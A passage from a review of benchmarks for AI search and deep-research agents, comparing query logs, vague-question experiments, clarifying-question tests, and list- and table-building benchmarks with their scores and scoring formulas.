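The DeepResearchGym log seems to support the benchmark writers. It contains 14.44 million searches that agents sent between June and December 2025. Ning and colleagues grouped these into 3.97 million sessions, each a run of related searches from one network address with no gap of more than ten minutes. A language model then sorted about 112,600 of the sessions into three kinds: 88.64% were fact-seeking, 7.41% involved reasoning and 3.96% were about how to do something.

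Almost nine sessions in ten are about facts, while Search Arena's figure is 19.3%. Both figures can be correct because they count different things, so the higher one doesn't necessarily show that tests of fact-finding match what users ask. Labelling errors are unlikely to explain the difference, since a second model agreed with 95% of a sample of the labels.

Search Arena's figure is based on what people typed, whereas Ning and colleagues counted agents' actions, which may include many small lookups for one long report. In one session from the log, an agent searched for Napoleon's campaigns, narrowed the search to Italy in 1796, widened it again and moved on to the expedition to Egypt. Those searches might have been for someone who wanted a date or a ten-page essay, or they might have run without any person involved.

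Pezzuti, Frieder and colleagues (2026), in *A Picture of Agentic Search*, show how little the searches can reveal about the original question. They gave small open agents questions from three collections and recorded every search, so that each search could be traced to its source. These are the average lengths for the largest agent, which has seven billion parameters, when it used a plain keyword search engine:

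| Collection | Kind of question | Words in the question | Words in the agent's searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO | Short factual | 6.4 | 6.2 |
| Researchy Questions | Open-ended | 7.8 | 7.5 |
| HotpotQA | Several linked facts | 15.7 | 8.3 |

The agent shortened the HotpotQA questions by roughly half, and its searches for open-ended questions were only about a word longer than its searches for simple facts, so it would be hard to tell from a search's length whether it began with a broad question. Small agents like these may search less inventively than commercial ones, but commercial agents' searches also differ greatly from the prompts. In the conversations that Amani and colleagues studied, the latest prompt accounted for only about 30% of the terms in an agent's first searches, while the whole conversation accounted for about 80%. DeepResearchGym does not receive the prompt or the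 conversation.

The studies also label questions differently. Ning and colleagues told their labelling model to count definitions and lists as fact-seeking, but in Search Arena a request to list the main functions of the US Congress counts as information synthesis. A request for a full table of Taylor Swift's concerts would presumably count as fact-seeking in the DeepResearchGym log, even though it is a demanding breadth task. *Demand-Side Measurement for Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) applies an older scheme from keyword search to a million simulated shoppers and gets 78.3% "informational". It warns that the figure is specific to that collection and set of labels.

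Ning and colleagues also labelled only sessions of two to ten searches. Nearly half of all sessions had only one search, and about a tenth of the rest had more than ten. An agent gathering material for a long report could easily run more than ten searches on one topic, so some of the sessions most like deep research may be missing from the 88.64%.

### Who was using the service

The 14.44 million searches came from 558 network addresses. One address can represent many people, such as everyone at a university, or a single machine running an experiment overnight.

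Most of the log probably comes from automated runs, judging by a later study, *Welfare-Enhancing Mechanism Design for Agent Ecosystems* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2026). To get a stream of requests from returning clients, the study started from nearly the same log and kept addresses that were active on at least three days and averaged no more than 50 sessions per active day, which is already a lot for one person. Only 87 addresses passed, with 9,771 requests between them, less than a thousandth of the total. The other 469 had sent about 30,000 requests each on average.

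The purpose of those runs is harder to establish. They may have been benchmark tests, in which case the log would partly show what benchmark writers ask. To check, Ning and colleagues compared a million of the logged searches with the questions in four benchmarks (GAIA, FRAMES, Humanity's Last Exam and WebWalkerQA). They found that fewer than 0.4% of the searches were close in meaning to any benchmark question, and concluded that the log reflects varied, open-ended use.

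One weakness of the check is that it left out many popular tests, including BrowseComp and HotpotQA. In one of the paper's examples from the log, an agent searched for the headquarters of Oberoi Hotels and then for the chain's parent company. *BRIEF* (2024), a paper on compressing retrieved documents, reproduces a HotpotQA question about which city the Oberoi family's hotel company has its head office in. The match could be a coincidence, but this would be an unusual question for two unrelated people to ask.

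The check is also weak because it compares whole benchmark questions with individual searches. An agent solving a BrowseComp puzzle might begin by searching for television shows with fewer than 50 episodes. That search covers only one of about seven clues, so it may not look much like the full question. Benchmark traffic could therefore make up much more than 0.4% of the log.

The log is still useful for judging benchmarks. It shows that agents spend a lot of their time looking up facts, whatever their users wanted, so an agent that is bad at finding facts will probably be bad at most other tasks too. It also shows agents getting stuck. In fact-seeking sessions, about a third of the steps from one search to the next were near-repetitions, rising to 43% by the ninth step. Ning and colleagues caution that some of this may be deliberate checking, and the log doesn't record whether any session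 succeeded. But if an agent keeps rewording a failed search, deep-search tests should expose that.

### Adjusting a score for what people ask

With figures for how often people make each kind of request, we can estimate how well an agent would do in actual use:

> expected score in use = Σ (share of requests of each type × score on that type)

The Σ means we do the multiplication for each type of request and add the results. The shares must add up to 1.

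Suppose an agent scores 80% on lookups and 40% on everything else. It would score 80% on a benchmark made up only of lookups. On Search Arena's mix of questions, 19.3% of which are lookups, its expected score would be 0.193 × 80 + 0.807 × 40, or about 48%.

Now suppose a rival scores 70% on lookups and 50% on everything else. It would lose by ten points on the lookup benchmark. Which agent is better in use depends on the share of lookups:

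| Share of lookups | First agent | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| 19.3% (Search Arena's main intents) | 48% | 54% |
| 43% (Search Arena prompts wanting one checkable answer) | 57% | 59% |
| 88.64% (DeepResearchGym's fact-seeking sessions) | 75% | 68% |

With these invented scores, someone who took the DeepResearchGym figure as a measure of what people ask would choose the first agent, which would be the wrong choice for Search Arena's users on either estimate. The two agents tie when lookups make up exactly half of the requests, so a buyer choosing between them only needs to know whether the true share is above or below half.

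The shares of lookups and other requests matter only because each agent is better at something. If one agent were better at both kinds of request, a buyer should pick it whatever the mix, and the choice of benchmark would affect only how good the agents looked.

The formula is only a guide, mainly because benchmarks for different tasks use different scales. A score of 80% on lookups means four answers in five were right. A score of 40% on reports might mean the average report met 40% of the points in a rubric, and such a report could be useful but incomplete, or not worth reading. If the rubric's writers added twenty harder points, the score might fall to 25% without any change in the reports. For breadth tasks, *WideSearch* has an all-or-nothing measure under which an agent whose tables were all 99% correct could get 0%.

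Averaging such numbers is a bit like averaging Celsius and Fahrenheit temperatures. A common scale would help, such as the share of answers that the person who asked would accept, but few benchmarks measure that. Without a common scale, a developer can still apply the formula to two agents given the same tests and check whether the result holds under a stricter or more lenient conversion of the report scores.

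The formula also assumes that the test questions of each type are about as hard as the ones people ask. A BrowseComp score is a poor substitute for a lookup score, even though BrowseComp's questions have short factual answers. An agent that answers 40% of them correctly may well get nearly every question like "Who invented lambda calculus?" right. SimpleQA's questions are closer to lookups in length and form, but their topics are more obscure than the ones people usually ask about.

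Asta's log doesn't provide suitable shares because its labels overlap. The percentages for ScholarQA add up to about 164%, so someone would first have to assign each query to a single type. Counting requests also treats them all as equally important. A person may ask ten idle questions about football and one about whether to have an operation, and would probably not want the football questions to count for ten times as much as the medical one.

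### Who is missing

Search Arena collected its prompts on a website for comparing language models, where traffic jumped when a company released a major new model. Many of the visitors were probably enthusiasts, which would help explain why technology comparisons were the largest topic among the English prompts, at 22%. The site's terms also told visitors not to enter private information and warned that the site might publish what they wrote, so someone with an embarrassing symptom or a dispute with a landlord had good reason to ask elsewhere. An agent most needs to know a person's circumstances for requests like these, so the collection probably understates how much it matters when users leave those details out.

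Search Arena offered ordinary chat models with search, but no deep research products. Few people would ask a chat model for a thirty-page market survey, so the share of requests that call for a long report may be higher on services that advertise long reports.

Asta's users are people with academic questions who agreed to share their data. Haddad and colleagues analysed only the first query of each PaperFinder conversation. People whom the tools served badly are also under-represented, because they tended not to come back. Only 10% of newcomers who got an error returned, compared with 53% of those whose first query worked. The log therefore over-represents the kinds of request that Asta already handled.

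DeepResearchGym searches fixed copies of English-language web pages, so nobody would use it to look up last night's match or this week's train strike. Its log therefore can't be used to estimate how much of agents' work depends on fresh information.

The donated chats that Amani and colleagues studied come closest to everyday use, but the agents searched in only about 6% of the exchanges. Whether a prompt counts as a "search request" in such data depends on both what the person needs and whether the model decides to search, so a log of the prompts for which ChatGPT searched would leave out many for which Claude would have searched. Searching has become more common over time on all four services, and it is more common for travel questions than for health questions.

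These logs include people who use a conventional search engine only as a comparison, though there are a great many of them. *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset* (2026) examines search data prepared under the European Union's Digital Markets Act, which contains 58 billion records from 30 European countries for August 2026 alone. If people take their quick questions to a search engine and save the complicated ones for a chatbot, lookups will be rarer among chatbot prompts than among all the questions people have. As more people switch to agents for everything, simple lookups could make up a larger share of the questions agents receive.

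People's search habits are changing even on conventional search engines. The average query on Semantic Scholar grew from 4.8 words in 2022 to more than six in 2025, and Haddad and colleagues suspect that people had learned from AI tools to expect more from a search engine. Search Arena's prompts date from spring 2025, so its shares may be out of date.

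## Experiments that remove details from the question

Fewer than half of the queries in Asta's log include any constraint, whereas a benchmark question usually contains everything the agent needs. To measure how missing details affect an agent's performance, researchers remove something from a complete question and give both versions to the same agent. This isolates the effect better than comparing two benchmarks, because the subject and the scoring stay the same.

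### Removing scope, terms and preferences

In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) first studied what people leave out of their questions. For two weeks, three junior researchers put questions from their own work to DR Tulu, an open deep research agent. When a report missed what they wanted, they rewrote the question and tried again. In 176 of the 203 pairs of first and last questions, the last version added information. Of those 176, 45% added scope, such as a period, place or population, 37% added an exact technical term, and 33% added a preference about the answer, such as the criteria for a comparison.

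The team then had GPT-5.4 mini remove the same kinds of detail from questions in three deep research benchmarks and checked the rewrites by hand. One question was about using an inhaled drug to treat bleeding after a tonsillectomy. When the rewrite left out the tonsillectomy, DR Tulu's report shifted toward people who cough up blood, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42.

Three agents answered both versions of each question: DR Tulu, Tongyi DeepResearch (another open model) and GPT-5.4 with DR Tulu's tools. An LLM judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored every answer from 0 to 1 by the original question's standards. The scores therefore show how well an agent that saw only the vague version served someone who wanted the full one:

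| Benchmark | Agent | Complete question | No preferences | No scope | Generic terms | All removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResearchQA | DR Tulu | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| | GPT-5.4 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| | Tongyi | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| ScholarQA-Bench | DR Tulu | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| | GPT-5.4 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
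| | Tongyi | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| DeepResearch Bench | DR Tulu | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| | GPT-5.4 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| | Tongyi | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.26 |

Removing all the details lowered scores by 60 to 65% on ResearchQA and by 26 to 53% on the other two benchmarks. When only one type of detail was removed, removing exact terms lowered scores the most on two of the benchmarks, while removing the scope lowered them slightly more on ScholarQA-Bench. Removing preferences usually had the smallest effect. However, each type of detail was tested on a different set of questions, because it could only be removed from questions that included it. Only 27 ResearchQA questions stated a preference, compared with 274 that stated a scope.

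Removing details from the questions, even all of them, did not significantly change the share of cited pages that supported the claims they were cited for. But the reports on vague questions often answered a different question, which a reader wouldn't discover by checking the links.

The agents seldom acknowledged that anything was missing. With all the details removed, DR Tulu and Tongyi asked for clarification in at most 2% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 13 to 18%. Sometimes the agents stated an assumption and went ahead, but mostly they continued as if the question were complete. No user was available to answer GPT-5.4's questions, so if its average includes those runs, its score fell partly because it asked for clarification. Scores usually fell more in runs where an agent stated an assumption than in runs where it didn't acknowledge a gap. Wen and colleagues suggest, reasonably, that agents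 detect only large gaps.

The largest drops in score are probably bigger than most users would see. For the last column, GPT-5.4 mini was instructed to remove "all the important details", and even a human expert couldn't answer some of the resulting questions. One rewrite replaced the name of a species with "a fungus", and nobody could work out which fungus was meant. When an agent can guess the missing words, its score may not drop at all. After "sodium hydroxide" became "a base" and "zeolite" became "a mineral adsorbent", DR Tulu still discussed both materials, and its score rose from 0.59 to 0.84.

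Removing details from the questions hardly changed the ranking of the agents. On ResearchQA and ScholarQA-Bench, the ranking was the same for complete questions and the vaguest ones. On DeepResearch Bench, the top two agents swapped places by a margin of a thousandth of a point. The choice of benchmark affected the ranking more, since GPT-5.4 came last on ResearchQA and first on ScholarQA-Bench. In these tests, using complete questions overstated how useful the agents would be but didn't lead to choosing the wrong one, though three agents are too few to show whether this holds generally.

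### A target and its look-alike

*InteractComp* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides a simulated user who can answer an agent's questions. Its annotators start with a little-known target and a popular thing that resembles it. In one case, the target is Hornussen, a Swiss team sport, and the look-alike is baseball. In both sports, two sides alternate between attack and defence, and players take turns to hit something that can travel at more than 100 miles an hour. The question lists only shared attributes like these and asks which sport they describe.

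The writer puts the features that distinguish Hornussen in a hidden context. Players hit a plastic puck with a whip-like swing of a long rod, and defenders stop it with wooden boards on a fan-shaped field about 300 metres long. This is answer-first construction, as in BrowseComp, except that the writer withholds the clues that would identify the answer.

The agent has up to ten rounds, and in each it can search the web, ask the simulated user a yes-or-no question, or give its answer. GPT-4o plays the user, with access to the hidden context, and may reply only "yes", "no" or "I don't know". For example, if the agent asks whether the players hit a ball, the reply should be "no", and the agent could then rule out baseball.

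The annotators confirmed that the first five pages of Google results weren't enough to answer a question. They also tried each question on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 without letting them ask anything, and revised the question if at least two models answered correctly. The finished benchmark has 210 questions, two-thirds in English and the rest in Chinese.

Of the 17 models tested, GPT-5 did best, with 13.73%. The highest score with the hidden context supplied was 71.50%, by OpenAI's o3. The results for these two models under each condition show where the difficulty lies:

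| What the model could use | GPT-5 | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Its memory only | 7.62% | 5.18% |
| Search | 9.52% | 8.81% |
| Questions to the user | 25.24% | 12.86% |
| Search and questions | 13.73% | 10.00% |
| The hidden context, without search | 67.88% | 71.50% |

Weak searching can't explain these results, because the models did best when they had the context and no search tool. GPT-5 also did better when it could only ask questions than when it could also search, presumably because it searched when it should have asked.

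### Overconfidence and bad questions

Deng and colleagues conclude that the agents' main fault is overconfidence. They warned every agent in its instructions that most questions had hidden complexities and that its first understanding was probably incomplete, but most agents asked very few questions. On a sample of 50 questions, raising the limit from 5 rounds to 20 increased the average number of questions GPT-5 asked from 1.1 to only 1.9, and its accuracy from 14% to 20%.

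The experimenters then required the agents to ask a minimum number of questions before answering. GPT-5's accuracy rose to 40% when it asked roughly nine. The model evidently had an ability that it didn't use without this requirement. A result from 50 test questions could easily be off by ten points, but an error of that size wouldn't account for the whole rise.

Overconfidence describes GPT-5 better than it does some of the other models. In 70.5% of its failures, GPT-5 answered after asking few or no questions. In 87.8% of Claude Sonnet 4's failures, the agent searched and asked questions but still chose the wrong candidate. Forcing Claude Sonnet 4 to ask questions raised its score only to 18%, and GPT-4o-mini, which already asked many, never scored above 6%. One agent given the Hornussen question asked the user four questions, all about features of hockey, and then answered "ice hockey"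 with 75% confidence.

Yes-or-no replies account for only part of the difficulty. When the simulated user could reply in ordinary sentences, GPT-5 scored 25.71%, still far below its score when it was given the context.

Deng and colleagues also report that, across 15 months of model releases, scores on BrowseComp rose from about 10% to 70%, while scores on InteractComp stayed between roughly 6% and 14%. They call asking clarifying questions a blind spot in the development of agents.

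Part of the contrast may arise because InteractComp's annotators revised questions that GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 could answer without asking for clarification. This would lower the scores of the newest models in particular and flatten any upward trend.

Ability on complete questions may still matter, despite the flat scores. Eight models took the test under two conditions, one where they were given the hidden context and one where they could search and ask questions. The same four, GPT-5, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1, led in both, though in a different order.

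### Newer models and a human comparison

The newest model in the InteractComp results is GPT-5, which several generations of models have since replaced. *FinInteract* (Wang, Kwok and colleagues, 2026) applies the same design to company accounts and includes newer systems. One of its 173 questions is about Meta's operating income but doesn't specify whether the person wants the figure for the whole company ($46.75 billion in 2023) or for its Family of Apps segment ($62.87 billion).

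In a pilot, Claude Sonnet 5 answered 44% of the questions as intended when it could read the filings and ask the user yes-or-no questions. Kimi K3 got 34% and GPT-5.6 got 30%. All three scored slightly higher when they couldn't ask the user. People working under the same rules got 30% of 50 questions right, so a low score doesn't show that agents are worse than people at clarifying a question. Working out what someone means through yes-or-no questions may be hard.

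Forcing the agents to ask questions had the opposite effect from the one in InteractComp. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 20.2% to 1.5% when it had to ask four rounds of questions, but reached 95.4% when the experimenters told it which interpretation the person meant. Its own questions had usually been about the right kind of ambiguity. Wang and colleagues infer that models often fail to use the reply when they answer. Whatever the cause, developers can't fix the problem just by instructing every agent to ask more.

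### Whether a question improves the search that follows

*InteractComp* and *FinInteract* both require one short answer. In *Clarify-Then-Search*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) test whether clarification helps an agent recover a larger body of information. They start with 518 queries based on real searches on Baidu, the Chinese search engine, and make a vague version of each by removing constraints. For instance, a query about the best European universities for a master's in AI might become one about the best universities for AI.

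An agent called WebDancer first answers the complete query. A language model divides the well-supported parts of what it found into separate statements, or "nuggets", and gives each a weight from 1 to 3. The model under test then sees only the vague query and writes one, two or three questions. A simulated user, who knows only the complete query, answers them. Another model adds the answers to the vague query, WebDancer searches again, and a judge checks which nuggets have come back:

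> restoration score = 100 × Σ (weight × credit) / Σ weight

The credit is 1 for a nugget that the new answer covers fully, 0.5 for one it covers partly, and 0 otherwise.

The vague queries scored 19.4 on their own. Asking one question raised the score to between 22.5 and 26.5, depending on which model wrote the question, and GPT-5.2 did best. Asking three questions raised it to between 26.2 and 28.3, and Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 Turbo did best. A score of 100 isn't a realistic ceiling, because even a second run on the complete query would probably turn up somewhat different pages.

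The gains are statistically clear under the main judge, but their size depends on the judge. GPT-5.2's single question yields an improvement of 7.0 points when the judge is ERNIE, which also plays the user and rewrites the queries, but 2.1 points with a GPT judge and 2.4 with a Claude judge. Huang and colleagues stress that the systems keep the same order under all three judges. Asking seems to help, though perhaps by much less than the headline figures.

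Models also wasted many of their questions in the benchmark. The simulated user replied "unknown" to 60 to 70% of first questions, because the complete query didn't contain the information. Questions about location, which made up 14 to 50% of first questions depending on the model, were wasted most often. Those that asked only about location got "unknown" 75 to 87% of the time. The models kept asking such questions even when they were allowed two or three.

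I suspect real people would find these questions more useful than the simulated user did. Someone who searches for a dentist without naming a city still knows which city they are in. The simulated user has only one sentence of information, so it treats anything the person didn't type as something they don't know.

### Gaps in the middle of a search

An agent may also discover an ambiguity only after several steps. DiscoBench, the benchmark in *When Search Agents Should Ask*, contains 211 multi-step tasks, mostly in Chinese, with 463 gaps or errors placed along the way. For example, two games by the same studio may both fit "won an award", or a list of the top three beer-festival cities may cover the whole world or only China. In some tasks the user has a fact wrong. If the agent asks a sensible question, the simulated user replies with a clue in ordinary language.

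Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, a model from ByteDance, did best with 43.1%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro with 40.8% and Claude Opus 4.7 with 39.8%. Five of the models also attempted unambiguous questions:

| Model | Unambiguous questions | Ambiguous questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.0% | 40.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.4% | 35.5% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 71.4% | 43.1% |
| Hunyuan 3.0 | 45.5% | 16.1% |
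| MiniMax M2.7 | 42.9% | 16.1% |

Doubao moves from third place to first, so the ranking of good agents with close scores can change when the questions become vague. The two weakest models stay far behind in both columns.

Reminding the agents to watch for ambiguity raised the average score of ten models from 28.6% to 33.7%. The agents became much better at noticing missing details, but several still failed to finish the chain of steps. With the reminder, Claude Opus 4.7 got further along its tasks on average but gave slightly fewer correct final answers.

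At the ambiguous steps, agents that searched and then asked the user succeeded 93.4% of the time. Agents that guessed succeeded 56.5% of the time after at most three searches and 51.9% after more. *When Search Agents Should Ask* interprets this as a sign that agents often see several candidates and keep searching when only the user could choose between them. That is probably right, but harder steps may also lead to both more searching and more mistakes, so the gap of about 37 points between asking and guessing early isn't a reliable measure of how much asking would have helped.

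### Asking, assuming or answering broadly

In all of these tests, the experimenters chose what the user meant and then hid some of it. InteractComp also always chooses the less popular candidate, so the obvious guess is always wrong, whereas a real user who describes a sport that sounds like baseball usually means baseball.

*FinInteract* shows how much the choice of intended meaning can matter. It records both the meaning that counts as correct and a "default" reading that a non-expert might assume. With access to the filings but not to the user, GPT-4o gave the intended answer 12.1% of the time and the default answer 37.0% of the time. Wang and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks, which accept only the default answer, make models look three times as capable as they are. But when five annotators saw the same questions and filings, they also chose the default reading 66% of the time.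 A guess that agrees with most readers is often a sensible one. (Some of the labels are debatable, too. In the Meta example, the default is the figure for the apps segment, though most people would surely expect the company's total.)

An agent with a vague request can ask, assume the likeliest meaning, or give an answer that covers several meanings. If all the quantities are on one scale, where 1 is as good as a perfect answer, asking is the best choice when

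> a − c > g and a − c > b

Here *a* is the expected value of the answer after a question, *c* is the burden of the question on the user, *g* is the expected value of the best guess, and *b* is the value of a broad answer. InteractComp makes *g* close to zero by choosing an unlikely target, and it accepts only one name, so a broad answer has no value. An agent should therefore nearly always ask. If we took DiscoBench's success rates at face value, *a* would be 0.93 and *g* 0.57, and asking would be better than guessing unless the burden of the question exceeded about a third of the value of a perfect answer.

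For many everyday requests, *b* is high. An agent can give and label both of Meta's figures in one sentence, which would satisfy either reader without a clarifying question. The parent in Plymouth would probably be happy with one suggestion for dry weather and another for rain. Someone who types "GLP-1 and diabetes" may not yet know what they want. If so, they couldn't answer a clarifying question, and an overview would give them something to react to.

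A clarifying question is more useful when the possible meanings of a request call for quite different work and only the user can choose between them. It is also more useful when the agent is about to spend twenty minutes on a report than in a quick chat, where the user may need only one more message to correct a wrong guess.

In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) try to measure *c*. They penalize an agent one unit for every question, up to one more if the question is hard to read, and up to one more if it wasn't worth asking. Two annotators compared pairs of conversations with equal numbers of questions. Leaving out ties, the annotators found the conversation with the higher penalty more tiring in 75% of their judgments. Pointless questions bothered them much more than long ones.

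In simulated customer service and shopping, a limit of three questions cut this cost by 36% and kept about 94% of the agents' average score. For web research, Zhang and colleagues removed clues from BrowseComp-Plus questions and gave the clues to a simulated user, who held between 2 and 20 per question and revealed one each time the agent asked. Limits of one to eight questions saved only about 16% of the cost and lowered the average score from 32.7 to 29.6. An agent may need to ask many times when each clue narrows the search, but few people would put up with that.

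Newer models may also be getting better at asking questions, although InteractComp's flat trend suggests otherwise. In simulated telecom support, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per conversation and scored 5.5 points higher than without asking, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and scored 31.9 points higher. This isn't web search, and two models don't establish a trend, but the results show that some current models can improve their scores substantially by asking only a few questions.

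Such gains may not carry over to real users, who may ignore a question, change their minds, or offer information the agent didn't ask for. In InteractComp, GPT-4o's replies agreed fairly well with those of two people who saw the same hidden context. That shows GPT-4o follows its instructions, but not that someone still unsure of what they need would reply the same way. DRACO avoids the problem by adding missing details to users' queries before testing agents on them.

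Zhang and colleagues found that changing how the simulated user behaves can reverse a result. They limited GPT-6 Astra to one question and had it review that question before sending it. The review raised its score by 11.7 points when simulated users revealed only what the agent asked for, but lowered it by 2.5 points when they followed the original benchmarks' instructions. Nobody knows which simulated user behaves more like a real one.

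## Tests that ask for many facts at once

A request can be clear and still take a lot of work. Suppose someone asks an agent for a list of every lighthouse in Britain that the public can climb. Most are easy to look up, but there may be no page that names them all. The agent has to gather names from tourist boards, trusts and council websites, and check that each tower is open.

An agent also has to merge duplicates. Smeaton's Tower appears on some pages as the old Eddystone lighthouse, and an agent that lists both names counts one building twice. But the present Eddystone lighthouse is a separate building that still stands out at sea, so the agent shouldn't merge every name that contains "Eddystone".

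An agent compiling a list must also decide when the list is complete without knowing how many items exist. An agent working on a BrowseComp puzzle can stop when one candidate fits every clue, but the agent listing lighthouses has no such signal. If ten searches in a row turn up nothing new, it may have found them all, or it may be looking in the wrong places. *DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) describes this as distinguishing "I have not found it yet" from "It does not exist", and argues that earlier benchmarks don't isolate the skill.

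### Precision, recall and exact match

Suppose 40 lighthouses meet the request. The agent returns 30, and 24 of those are right. Precision is the share of returned items that are right, and recall is the share of right items that the agent returned:

> precision = 24 / 30 = 0.80
>
> recall = 24 / 40 = 0.60

F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. It stays close to the lower one, so an agent can't get a high F1 by returning three safe answers or by returning every lighthouse in the country:

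> F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.96 / 1.40 ≈ 0.69

Exact match is 1 if the agent's list is the same as the reference list and 0 otherwise. Here it is 0, and it would still be 0 if the agent had found 39 of the 40 items and included no wrong ones, although F1 would then be 0.99.

The measure affects when an agent should stop adding items to its list. F1 also equals twice the number of right items divided by the combined length of the two lists, which here is 48 / 70. Adding one more doubtful lighthouse therefore raises the expected F1 if its chance of being right is more than half the current F1, or about 34%. Under exact match, the agent should add an item only if it is more likely right than wrong, assuming that its doubts about different items are independent. Gupta and colleagues write that F1 "strictly penalizes" agents that pad their lists with guesses. It does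 penalize wild guesses, but in this example a guess with a 40% chance of being right would raise the expected F1.

An agent could also estimate how many answers it is missing, using a method ecologists use to estimate animal populations. If two separate searches find 24 and 20 of the right lighthouses, and 12 appear in both, the total is probably near 24 × 20 / 12 = 40. But two searches on the same engine will tend to find the same famous lighthouses, so the estimate will usually be too low.

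### Lists that end in a short answer set

DeepSearchQA has 900 prompts in 17 fields, which expert annotators at Google wrote to resemble valuable real requests. One asks for all countries that have between one and two million people, a life expectancy of at least 75 and a measles immunization rate of at least 85%, according to World Bank data for 2023. Some prompts have a single answer and others a set. Three reviewers researched each question without seeing the answer, and the team dropped the questions that turned out to be ambiguous. An LLM judge decides whether two differently worded items are the same. These were the leading results at release:

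| Agent | Whole answer right | Nothing right | All right items plus wrong ones | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research | 66.1% | 10.0% | 10.3% | 81.9 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 65.2% | 14.1% | 8.1% | 79.0 |
| GPT-5 | 59.4% | 19.9% | 6.6% | 73.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 56.6% | 12.8% | 9.9% | 76.9 |

The remaining answers included some correct items but missed others. Such answers made up 13.7% of Gemini Deep Research's total, so it went on too long nearly as often as it stopped too soon.

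Some failures were mundane. On a question about airport punctuality, GPT-5 Pro found the right data in an Excel file, said it couldn't open the file, and gave up. When asked to list botanists with papers in a certain library who had never held a certain professorship, it didn't exclude those who had. Gupta and colleagues call this a failure to stop, but it looks more like an overlooked condition.

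Scores have risen a lot since then. LLM Reference's *DeepSearchQA* (2026), a leaderboard page, lists an F1 of 95.0 for Kimi K3, dated July 2026. OpenRouter (2026), a company that gives developers access to many models, tests different search engines on the same questions. Its best combination in August 2026, which used Claude Opus 5, reached 77.0% accuracy. The two scores come from different models and set-ups, so they aren't directly comparable, but agents now seem to handle most lists of this size.

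### Tables with hundreds of cells

WideSearch is much harder to complete. It has 200 tasks, half in English and half in Chinese, and each requires a table with specified columns. When Wong and colleagues first tested agents, most completed almost none of the tables, and the best completed 7%. Groups of several people got close to 100% when they had enough time and checked one another's work.

The tables average about 450 cells (Lan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025, *DeepWideSearch*), so exact match is a severe test. An agent with a 99% chance of getting each cell right, independently of the others, would fill in a 450-cell table without error in only about 1% of attempts.

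OpenRouter ran the benchmark of Wong and colleagues again in August 2026. Every model in the table below used Perplexity's search engine for up to 25 turns:

| Model | F1 by cell | Complete tables | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.0% | 21.0% | $0.83 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 83.4% | 22.0% | $0.17 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 77.1% | 20.0% | $0.10 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.2% | 20.2% | $2.14 |

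The models saw only excerpts from the search results and couldn't open the pages, so these scores probably understate what a full agent can do.

About a fifth of the tables are perfect, although the F1 is 84%. If errors were spread evenly, hardly any table would be perfect, so the errors must be concentrated in the others, which are presumably larger or draw on worse sources. A user therefore can't expect any particular table to score 84%.

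### Questions turned around

LiveDRBench, from Java and colleagues, has 100 tasks in eight categories. Many of them invert an existing task. For example, if the original task is to find which datasets a research paper used, the inverted task is to find the paper from its datasets. The objection to other questions written backward from their answers applies here too, although a researcher looking for prior work might well ask something similar.

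Twenty of the tasks require a complete list. In one, the agent must find every animated film, excluding anime, that has a critics' rating of at least 95% on Rotten Tomatoes and runs for 80 to 85 minutes. The agent has to go through 80 to 140 candidates to find the 8 to 30 that qualify. OpenAI's Deep Research did best in 2025, with a precision of 0.81 and a recall of 0.53, so it missed nearly half of the items. Its recall was also well below its precision (0.46 against 0.69) when it had to find earlier papers that anticipated a research idea. Java and colleagues find the film result telling because the method is obvious and the only difficulty is the work of carrying it out.

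The benchmark also checks evidence, so an agent that names the right material but cites the wrong paper gets no credit. On tasks that ask for both, OpenAI's system had an F1 of 0.74 for the papers and 0.50 for the materials, but only 0.31 when both had to be right. Its F1 across all 100 tasks was 0.55.

On the open web, the reference list may be incomplete. Java and colleagues checked every claim that the tested systems made and added the correct ones to the answer key. This is fair to those systems, but a later agent would score lower on precision if it found a correct film that was missing from the key.

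DeepWideSearch requires an agent to solve a puzzle and fill in a table. For 85 of its 220 questions, annotators took a deep-search puzzle, mostly from BrowseComp-ZH, and asked for a table about the answer. One of these questions describes a Chinese athlete without naming him. The agent must identify him as the badminton player Lin Dan and then list his competition results from 2010 to 2020. The other 135 questions are WideSearch tasks with a name replaced by a puzzle.

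The best system, an agent called WebSailor running Claude Sonnet 4, completed 2.39% of the tables on average over four runs, though it identified the subject of the question 70.9% of the time. On the questions adapted from WideSearch, the models and agents found the subject in 88.8% of attempts on average, but their F1 by cell was only 34.8%. Finding the subject was evidently easier than filling in the table. Searching didn't reliably help with the table, since the same models had a higher average F1 when they answered from memory (26.6%) than when they worked as agents (20.8%). Lan and colleagues found that agents ran out of room for what they had read in about a quarter of cases, and that some produced broken tables or gave up after one failed step. These are 2025 systems, and newer ones would presumably do better.

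Lan and colleagues concede "slight differences" between their questions and real ones. The differences seem larger, because someone who wants Lin Dan's results will nearly always know his name. DeepWideSearch is more useful for separating two skills than for estimating how well an agent would serve users.

### Questions that arose from browsing

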